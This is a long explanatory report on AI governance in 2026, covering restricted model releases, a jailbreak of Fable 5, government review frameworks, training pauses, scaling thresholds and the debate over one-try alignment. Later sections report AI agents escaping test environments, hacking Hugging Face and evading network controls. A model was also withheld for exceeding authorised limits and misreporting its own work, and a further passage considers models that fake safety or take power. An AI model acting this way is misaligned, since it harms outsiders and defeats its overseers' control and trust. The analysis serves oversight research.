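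The later figures are higher but less reliable. On 22 May, Anthropic's public dashboard showed 1,596 reported flaws of every severity, 97 of them repaired (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). The security company VulnCheck later found 421 repairs on the dashboard but only 202 in the list behind it. The security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained that almost nothing was fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust its data (Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Keeping the details of unrepaired flaws secret is normal practice and protects users, but it also prevents outsiders from checking most of the results. The mismatched totals make this problem harder to overlook.

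Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, produced more repairs than this. Customers of a new Anthropic product used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic explains that these companies were fixing their own code and didn't have to rely on volunteers. The speed of repair seems to have depended more on who was responsible for the code than on how good the model was at finding flaws.

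Software companies released many more patches in the following months. Brinqa, which sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, reports that the monthly total tied the record in April and broke it in June and again in July. Mythos does not account for all of the increase, because by then Microsoft and others had built their own AI systems for finding flaws.

A patch protects only the people who install it, and it can show attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic warned of a dangerous interim period in which people find flaws quickly but repair them slowly. In this mixed state, Glasswing increased the number of known but unrepaired flaws while trying to reduce the number of unknown ones.

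According to Open Source Security (2026), attackers exploited no more vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the same period a year earlier, although the number disclosed rose steeply. The restriction may have worked, but it is equally possible that the danger was smaller than Anthropic feared, or that attacks were under way and nobody had noticed them yet. Mythos had also been public knowledge for only three of the six months.

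### How long the lead lasted

About three weeks after Glasswing began, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published results for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI was already selling to the general public. One of the institute's tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which no model had completed before Mythos. Mythos completed it in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). On shorter expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% and Mythos 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

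The UK AI Security Institute reports that a newer version of Mythos completed the network attack in six of ten attempts, against three for GPT-5.5. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, which involved an industrial control system. The first result is only weak evidence that Mythos is better, because with so few attempts, two equally good models would still produce a gap that large in Mythos's favour almost one time in five. Its success in the second simulation makes a real lead more likely.

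Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months may have been about right for the whole industry, but within weeks OpenAI, its closest rival, had nearly matched the version that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release. By the time the first few dozen serious open-source flaws had been repaired, any OpenAI customer could use a model of similar skill, within the limits of its safeguards. Partners that fixed their own products in April, as Mozilla did, benefited more from the head start.

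### The bypass

The government issued its June order after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning a way around its safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of dangerous abilities. Anthropic had a stake in these findings because it wanted to redeploy its model, though it also says the government's own testers agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

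Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would, if applied generally, halt every new release by every leading developer. That is probably true, since Anthropic doubts that anyone can make a model immune to jailbreaks. But when officials heard, three days after the launch, that someone had bypassed the safeguards on a powerful hacking tool, they could not immediately know how narrow the gap was. Anthropic could also restore access later, so if the withdrawal was a mistake, users lost 18 days of access, while a mistaken decision to wait might have done much more harm.

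There was no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since begun drafting one. Their proposal scores each jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion.

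Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests.

Two months of Glasswing could not have exposed this fault, because the partners were using Mythos without Fable's restrictions. The restricted stage tested the model's abilities, and the public launch was the first wide trial of the safeguards. OpenAI kept its safeguards on during the GPT-5.6 preview and said it wanted to learn whether they stopped misuse and whether they interfered with normal work. Approved partners would be good at noticing interference, but they had little reason to attack the system. To test it against attacks, OpenAI relied on outside testers and more than 700,000 hours of computing on advanced chips to search for universal jailbreaks.

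### The government's gate

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that encourages, but does not require, developers to give the government early access to frontier AI models, meaning the most capable ones (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The government gets up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners do. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14 (BGR Group, 2026). The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

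Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, a separate power, to take Fable 5 off the market. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI could hardly refuse a request after seeing that. When Axios reported in July that the administration had given GPT-5.6 the "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

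In early August, officials finished the voluntary framework that the order called for and showed it to the largest companies, but did not publish it. Axios pieced together its contents from people who had seen it (*Scoop*, 2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Models under review stay in high-security environments with detailed records of who uses them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers complained of being shut out.

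The campaign group Protect Democracy has sued four federal agencies for details, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) shows that the administration was still withholding them in early November. Officials also told the government's AI testing centre to stop publishing its model reviews while they implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

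OpenAI complied with the process but objected to it. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it said that government control of access should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users who need them, including those who defend computer systems. The evidence from open-source repairs gives this some support. If too few people are available to fix software, limiting a model to 20 companies leaves most of those people without it.

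TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release* (2026) reports that the administration believed a staggered release would let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments got the model. A government can also make all American developers wait. Anthropic's restraint with Mythos lost much of its effect once GPT-5.5 was on sale, whereas a government restriction on both companies would have delayed both models.

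Some critics accept that the government should be able to restrict a model, so the argument is mostly about who sets the rules and whether they are public. The Center for American Progress thinks the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure and a right to go to court. It warns that under secret rules, a president could give one political party early access to the best models before an election and deny it to the other. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process that Congress has written into law.

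The framework's most puzzling feature is that it covers closed models, which a company can withdraw within hours, but not open models, whose weights nobody can recall once they are published. This omission matters less while open models are clearly weaker than the best closed ones. But Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was among the models that matched Fable 5 on the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report.

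### The gap between internal and public models

Both Glasswing and the government's review control when outsiders get a model. In July 2026 a member of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argued in AI Futures Notes that this may be the wrong point to control, because the company has already been using the model itself by then.

The argument is that a company could use a new model internally to do AI research and help build a stronger successor. If the first model has goals its makers did not intend, it may pass them on. After several rounds of this, the company could have a system able to take power from people. A safety review before public release would then come too late, because the system could pretend to be safe or outmanoeuvre the people deciding about it. It could also escape, or rivals could steal it. Competition would push the company to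 release it anyway.

Delaying a public release can do harm, because it widens the gap between what a company is using and what everyone else can see. Voters and governments know less about what is coming and react later, and power becomes more concentrated in a few companies. Outside researchers have only weaker models to study and work with. In the author's view, sharing a model with selected partners, as Glasswing did, loses most of the benefits of a public release.

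The same delay matters more when progress is faster. The UK AI Security Institute cites results in which the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Fable 5 reached the public 105 days after Anthropic began using Mythos. If internal models keep improving at that rate, after a 105-day delay the company's best model can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the public's best model can. If progress became twice as fast, the tasks would be about 3.1 times as long.

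The author takes the objection about misuse most seriously, because withholding a model does reduce the chance that someone uses it for a cyberattack or a biological weapon in the next few months. The author thinks the risk of catastrophe from models at the level of Mythos is quite low, but expects real trade-offs with later models and is unsure whether withholding them would do more good than harm over one to five years. Permanently keeping public models well behind internal ones might give defenders the largest advantage, but it would cost the companies a great deal of money. If they ever gave up the policy, society would face a sudden jump in AI capabilities without having prepared for it.

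Another objection is that public release speeds up AI research everywhere, since competitors can use the model in their own work or train cheaper models on its answers. The author calls this plausibly the biggest downside of releasing early, but guesses that the benefits outweigh it.

The author tentatively recommends that companies and governments not delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use. For models that can do most AI research on their own, the best policy might even be to reverse the usual order and release a model publicly before using it for research inside the company. The author also worries that existing laws widen the gap, because the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both attach requirements to release.

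This argument and the case for Glasswing are about different dangers. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review that the Center for American Progress quotes, distinguishes harm that people cause with AI on purpose from harm that AI causes by malfunctioning, including loss of human control. Limiting who can use a model is one safeguard against the deliberate kind. OpenAI and Anthropic combine it with training the model to refuse, classifiers that block dangerous answers, and account monitoring. None of this does much about a model that misbehaves while its own developer is using it. A restricted first stage still makes sense for software attacks, where the danger comes from outsiders who get hold of the tool, and a hospital with unpatched computers might not share the author's low estimate of that risk.

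Events in 2026 nevertheless gave the AI Futures argument some support. OpenAI had to explain how its autonomous agents coordinated during an incident involving Hugging Face, according to Nolan, and similar incidents followed. Reuters reported in December that both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases in which AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The models harmed outsiders while still being tested. The test was in effect the first release, as with a gene drive in an outdoor cage, so controls on public release would not have protected those outsiders.

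The August framework does little about this. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, so the government would usually see a model only after the company had used it for weeks or months. A House bill introduced in July would go further by requiring large developers to publish safety rules for internal use as well as for release, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office.

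On 3 December the White House announced that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models. They will also announce a process for controls meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways" (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Such controls could apply from the first day a company uses a model, but they would not slow development, which the AI Futures author also proposed.

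## Scaling AI in steps: thresholds, pauses and proposed limits

Restricted release limits who can use a model but does not stop the company from training a stronger one. Since 2023, AI companies have tied the decision to train stronger models to capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards or stop. In 2026, OpenAI paused training twice, Anthropic postponed its next model, and both companies called for limits that would also bind their rivals.

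### How a threshold works

Anthropic published the first such rules, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels. Staff test each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and a model that has them needs higher-level protections. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first model to need Level 3 protections, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

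A threshold is useful only if someone tests for it in time. Anthropic's policy in force in May 2025 required a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) or after six months' worth of other improvements. Anthropic also promised to monitor each model's abilities during training, and to pause training if they matched those of a model that needed Level 3 security and that security was not in place.

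Anthropic has revised the policy several times. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, quotes successive versions side by side.

| Version | What Anthropic promised if its safeguards were not ready |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | Pause scaling or delay the release of new models |
| 2.0 (2024) | Act promptly to reduce the risk, if necessary with interim measures |
| 2.2 (2025) | Pause training of a model that matches one needing Level 3 security |
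| 3.0 (2026) | Delay a highly capable model while Anthropic clearly leads its competitors |

Anthropic said openly that it made the last change because it wanted promises that one company could realistically keep. A careful company that stops alone may fall behind, and the condition about leading avoids that. But the condition also means that the promise to delay lapses when the race is close. OpenAI was selling a model nearly as good at hacking as Mythos within weeks of Mythos's announcement, so the condition may seldom hold for long.

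Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration, so Anthropic could apply it before the evidence was complete, which is sensible when the evidence is likely to arrive late.

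### Faster progress and closer gates

Five days before that filing, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had given METR internal data and let it interview staff. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

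Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster. In his full reply, published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also said that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

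Faster progress shortens the time between thresholds, but safeguards may take as long to build as before. Suppose a company used to reach a new threshold every eight months and needs five months to prepare the safeguards for each one. The eight and five months are invented, but the speeds in the table span METR's range.

| Speed of progress | Months to the next threshold | Months spent waiting for safeguards | Share of time spent waiting |
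|---|---|---|---|
| Old speed | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.3 times | 6.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 times | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 3 times | 2.7 | 2.3 | 47% |

At the old speed of progress, the company could keep its promise without ever pausing. At three times that speed, it would have to pause for almost half the time, so the promise would become a much greater burden and the company would have more reason to change the rule. Checks at fixed intervals also become less protective as progress speeds up, because at double speed six months bring as much progress as a year did before.

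AI could speed up safety work too, which would shorten the wait. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI to help with safety research, but not quickly enough to keep pace with a sudden burst of progress in training. Companies also decide how much to devote to safety. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude has led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development since August. In one week in July, safety work received 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research.

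### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out two main thresholds. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier and needs safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm and needs safeguards during development as well.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have Critical ability in cybersecurity. Other OpenAI models had recently escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, explains that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, which often involve running code and using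 tools. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained and tested at smaller scale.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring, using roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were expected to stop the activity. Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

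The new safeguards failed within about a month. On 20 September an agent in an offline training exercise got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the automatic switch did not work, and that staff stopped the run two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October.

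OpenAI had relied on a safety case, a written argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. The case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. Because OpenAI had written these assumptions down, it could see which one had failed and what to fix before restarting. But it paused only after the agent had got out, and it had let the agent run because a review of the same systems had missed the flaw.

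During the pause, OpenAI used its own agents to attack the remaining connections between its training systems and the outside world, and the agents found weaknesses in almost every one. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company restarted training with no internet access. Training offline is safer, but a model may now first encounter the open internet later, when more people depend on the model.

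OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the stages the company now uses. In research, models run in sealed environments. A model must pass a safety review before employees may use it for practical work, and another before public release. OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring during research, and more on the model's own good behaviour as its access widens.

Both later gates have stopped a model at least once. In July OpenAI said that limited staff use of a model built to work alone for long periods had revealed unwanted behaviour that earlier tests missed. It paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the model and let staff use it again. In the autumn OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised or report well enough on its own work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new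 model over safety concerns*.

### Anthropic's delay

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would use the time to protect its model weights from theft and improve its alignment work, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

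Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model internally for research that would make later models more capable. The rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. It also points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing to go public. It concedes that a false statement in such a filing would carry legal risk, so the schedule probably did move. But the size of the delay is known only from Anthropic, which also decides when it ends.

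Amodei wants Congress to make such checks mandatory. His proposed law would require risk assessments before training or internal use, place independent evaluators inside companies, and let regulators block training as well as release. It would also make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor.

### Limits measured by prediction

On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits that all leading developers would share. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards.

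Altman and Brockman want to measure progress mainly by perplexity, the measure that showed how weak Connor Leahy's copy of GPT-2 was. Lower perplexity means better predictions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published the company's scores on its own computer code as logarithms. The third column converts them back into perplexity, which is roughly the number of options a model is choosing between, assuming the logarithms are natural.

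| Model | Log-perplexity | Options | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A more recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki argues that important new abilities keep appearing as perplexity falls, though nobody could have predicted which would appear at what level. Tests of particular skills go out of date, but developers have used perplexity for years. He proposes that companies agree on a first perplexity limit and not cross it until they can monitor AI reliably enough, for example with a better method than reading the reasoning a model writes down. He does not propose a number for the limit.

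Perplexity misses much of what a model can do. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, a model almost three years older, despite being much more capable. Most of the gain came from training after the initial stage, especially in long reasoning, which perplexity does not measure. Companies also use different test data and split text into pieces differently, so their scores are hard to compare.

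Pachocki acknowledges these problems and adds another. Some text is unpredictable, so perplexity has a minimum, but nobody knows what it is. As models approach it, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger jumps in ability, so equal steps in perplexity would not carry equal risk.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, published the company's figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company near the limit could, for instance, choose test data that its model predicts badly. He also argued that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This seems the most serious objection, because reinforcement learning makes models more capable without lowering their perplexity and often gives them the tools and network connections that caused trouble at OpenAI.

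Altman and Brockman propose using perplexity alongside other evaluations, which partly answers Kaplan. A limit triggered when either perplexity or a test of practical ability reached a set level would be harder to evade than one based on perplexity alone. The companies would still have to agree on the tests and who runs them.

A simpler proposal limits the size of each step but sets no ceiling. Developers would raise training compute no more than threefold at a time, so a 27-fold increase would take at least three steps, and they could study the model at each one. Compute is easier to measure than ability because it depends on how many chips run and for how long. But if methods became three times as efficient between steps, tripling compute would raise effective compute ninefold. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thinks such efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration.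 Anthropic's earlier trigger, a fourfold rise in effective compute, included these gains.

### How firm the promises are

All these gates depend on companies keeping their rules when doing so becomes expensive. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven companies' safety policies. For each significant change, he checked whether the company's own account of the revision disclosed it.

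Companies published accounts of what changed in eight of the revisions. Those revisions contained 392 significant changes, and readers could not have identified 64% of them from the accounts. In about half of those cases, the account mentioned the general subject without saying what had changed, and in the rest it gave no useful hint. Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies also added 173 new commitments. If these are counted as changes, just under half of all changes were of this kind.

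In 2026, Meta changed its policy for models that its tests rate as high risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", according to its list of changes. The old policy also required Meta to reduce the risk to a moderate level, so the practical difference may be smaller than the wording suggests. But under the new policy, release is the expected outcome if Meta has strong evidence that its safeguards work.

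Google DeepMind made one of its thresholds less specific. The earlier version applied when AI made AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, and gave a doubling as an example. The revised version compares progress with "historical rates" and gives no number, though the announcement said only that the company had sharpened its definitions. Readers could have compared METR's estimate for Anthropic with a doubling, but it is hard to say whether the estimate exceeds the new threshold.

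Zhu relied on AI models for much of the classification and settled the disputed cases himself. No other person classified the changes independently. The models disagreed most about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, and agreed much more on whether a commitment had weakened. Zhu does not claim that companies deliberately hid anything. A company may weaken a rule because experience has shown it was badly written, and a policy that nobody could revise would soon be useless.

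Vague wording can have the same effect as a revision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any one company seeming reckless. Zhu notes that OpenAI's 2025 policy lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protections.

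Outside checks are becoming more common. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal models, training data and monitoring systems. Evaluators with that access can find out whether a company is breaking its rules, but they can't make it stop.

### The overhang objection

Critics of pauses argue that stopping can make the next step larger. During a pause, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods. When the pause ends, a company can use the added chips and methods in one training run and produce a model far more capable than any that anyone has studied. People call this stored capacity an overhang.

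Its size depends on how long the pause lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that the supply of chips and the efficiency of methods each triple every year, so that effective compute could grow ninefold a year.

| Length of pause | Growth stored up |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9% |
| 6 weeks | 29% |
| 6 months | 3 times |
| 1 year | 9 times |
| 2 years | 81 times |

On these assumptions, OpenAI's two-week pause and Anthropic's six-week delay stored up very little. The objection applies much more strongly to a pause of a year or more that ends all at once.

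Even then, companies could use the stored capacity gradually. After a one-year pause, they could take two threefold steps instead of one ninefold step. But if they took both within a month, testers would have little time to learn from the first, so the rule would also need a minimum time between steps. Competition would make that minimum hard to keep, because every company would have the chips to go further and would know that its rivals did too.

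Governments could also try to prevent the overhang by limiting chip production or research on better methods, but research is much harder to observe than a large training run. A long pause might also discourage investment in new chips. That effect may be modest, since companies would still need chips to run existing models for users.

OpenAI's perplexity scores are a partial example of an overhang that formed without a pause. The scores changed little overall between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply in 2026. The new abilities in mathematics and hacking arrived with this improvement, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's models kept improving in other ways throughout, but it shows that the means for a large step can build up while one measure of progress barely changes.

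The value of a pause depends on what people learn during it. If researchers spend a year developing reliable ways to monitor AI, a ninefold jump afterwards could be safer than a threefold jump now. If they learn little, the larger jump happens with the same safeguards.

### A slowdown to 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. The group wants AI companies in several countries to scale up slowly, over perhaps a decade, under a deal between the major powers that includes a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Axios' *First look* quotes co-author Thomas Larsen, who expects development to take one year on the present course.

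A steady slowdown would build up less unused capacity than a complete stop, because companies would keep using new chips and methods in small steps. It would also leave time between steps for safety research and new laws. In the invented example above, a slowdown would let a company that needed five months to prepare its safeguards finish them before each threshold.

The delay would do a lot of harm if AI's benefits are as great as its developers expect. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and the delay might postpone some of those cures. Systems well short of superintelligence could still produce others, so the harm depends on how much of the benefit requires the last and most dangerous steps.

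The plan also depends on each country being able to check whether the others are keeping to it. Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author and a former OpenAI researcher, wants companies to share "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work. That would include the training methods that Anthropic removed from METR's report for fear of helping others go faster. Publishing these methods would do less harm if every leading developer were under the same limits, but a developer outside the deal could use them to catch up.

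## Whether the step to superintelligence can be staged

A slower schedule, such as the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, would give people time to study each AI system before anyone built the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that this would leave the main danger in place. In their view, however many small steps come first, there will eventually be a first AI that can defeat its makers if it chooses to. Everything the makers know by then will have come from AIs that could not defeat them. If those lessons do not apply, nobody will be able to go back and try again.

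### The one-try argument

Yudkowsky and Soares's case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) concerns alignment, which means getting an AI to do what its makers intend, even when nobody can check or stop it. Developers train AI on tasks that people can grade, in settings where a mistake does little harm, but a superintelligence would have options that never came up in training. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay that disputes the book's conclusion, gives the example of an AI that becomes able to replace people with puppets that praise it. Developers cannot reward an AI in training for turning down an option it does not yet have.

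Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence built with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and they want a worldwide ban on its development. The claim that there is only one try is narrower, and is compatible with slow progress and useful experiments on weaker systems. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that none of the difficulties would be impossible to solve with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

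### Two space probes and the Maginot Line

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky uses three historical failures to explain why a plan for correcting mistakes does not turn one try at artificial superintelligence (ASI) into many.

NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to deteriorate. Its designers had expected to need to fix things after launch, so they had built the lander to accept new software by radio. On 11 November 1982, engineers sent an update to change how it used the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the engineers never regained contact, so they could not send a correction. The equivalent ways to correct an AI system are shutting it down and retraining it, which work only while the system cannot prevent them.

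NASA lost contact with the $813 million Mars Observer after an eleven-month flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics, had flown other probes and could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but no ground test could exactly reproduce eleven months of slow leakage without gravity. The Saturn V had a similar fault, a fuel line that broke only in a vacuum, but NASA discovered it on a flight without a crew.

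The third example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 to stop a sudden German attack. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected an army to take at least three days, and probably a week, to get through it, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans got through faster than that, and France fell.

Yudkowsky uses the German invasion of France to answer people who expect AI to advance gradually. The invasion was gradual in that battalions crossed the border one after another, but the French did not have time to learn from the first and rebuild their defences before the rest arrived. France also had many chances to win battles but only one to win the war. In the same way, he argues, a developer can correct many small faults in an AI and still have only one try at the step to superintelligence.

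AI adds a further difficulty because, unlike a valve, an AI system may know that it is being tested. Yudkowsky compares the problem to deciding whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by watching how they handle ten dollars. The person may be equally greedy in both cases but see that the smaller sum is not worth stealing. A test that is safe because little is at stake may therefore fail to show how the system would behave when the stakes are high.

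Three failures cannot show how often first tries fail. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising in safer situations that are similar enough to the real one. Yudkowsky replies that competent engineers only attempt projects whose basic principles they already understand, and that nobody understands the inside of an AI nearly as well as NASA understood space. This is a stronger argument than the historical examples because it gives a reason why practice might not be enough for AI in particular.

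The one-try argument shows that a failure would be final, but it is still hard to estimate how likely one is. Suppose that twenty things change when an AI becomes able to defeat its makers, and each has a 95% chance of causing no trouble. If they are independent, the chance that all twenty go well is only about 36%. If they all depend on one underlying fact, such as whether the AI really is disposed to follow instructions, the chance could be close to 95%.

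### Training a slightly stronger successor

The most direct reply is that the leap can be made in small steps. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a chain in which people align an AI about as capable as themselves, that AI aligns a slightly stronger one, and so on, so that no system has to align one vastly more intelligent than itself.

Suppose AI agents can reliably do research that would take a human expert a year, and people can still check whether the agents follow instructions. Developers could ask them to build a successor that people can trust with two-year projects, if building it is at most a one-year project. Many of the weaker agents could grade the stronger one together. They could also collect difficult forecasting questions about past events and withhold the answers, which would let them grade forecasts they could not have made themselves.

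The chain's other advantage is the amount of labour it provides. Ten thousand copies of an excellent researcher, each working ten times as fast as a person, would do 100,000 person-years of research in a year. The essay concedes that some research may have to happen in sequence, where extra copies help less. The plan also relies on heavy internal deployment for AI research, which has its own risks.

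Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), takes the one-try problem more seriously and calls it "generalization without room for mistakes". In his account, developers have to use tests in situations where an AI can do only limited damage to predict how it will behave in situations where it could take control. Each new generation may require another such prediction. But if the first one succeeds, that would be evidence that the method works, and developers would have a capable AI to help with the next.

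Carlsmith also thinks that developers can aim for something easier than perfect values. An AI that shapes the whole future according to its own goals would need exactly the right ones, since a small error could ruin the result, whereas an AI that follows instructions safely needs only to reject the harmful options it encounters. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith compares this with software that recognises cats, which can be reliable enough to use without agreeing with people about every picture. He was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this, but was speaking for himself. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he too thinks it extremely dangerous to rely on AI smarter than humans to refuse power.

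In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the proposal to let AI do the alignment work. They argue that an AI able to solve the problem would have to surpass humanity's geniuses, and that nobody could trust such an AI before solving the problem. The essay's author thinks that agents capable of one-year research projects would be enough, and sees no reason why training on such projects would not produce agents that behave well on similar ones.

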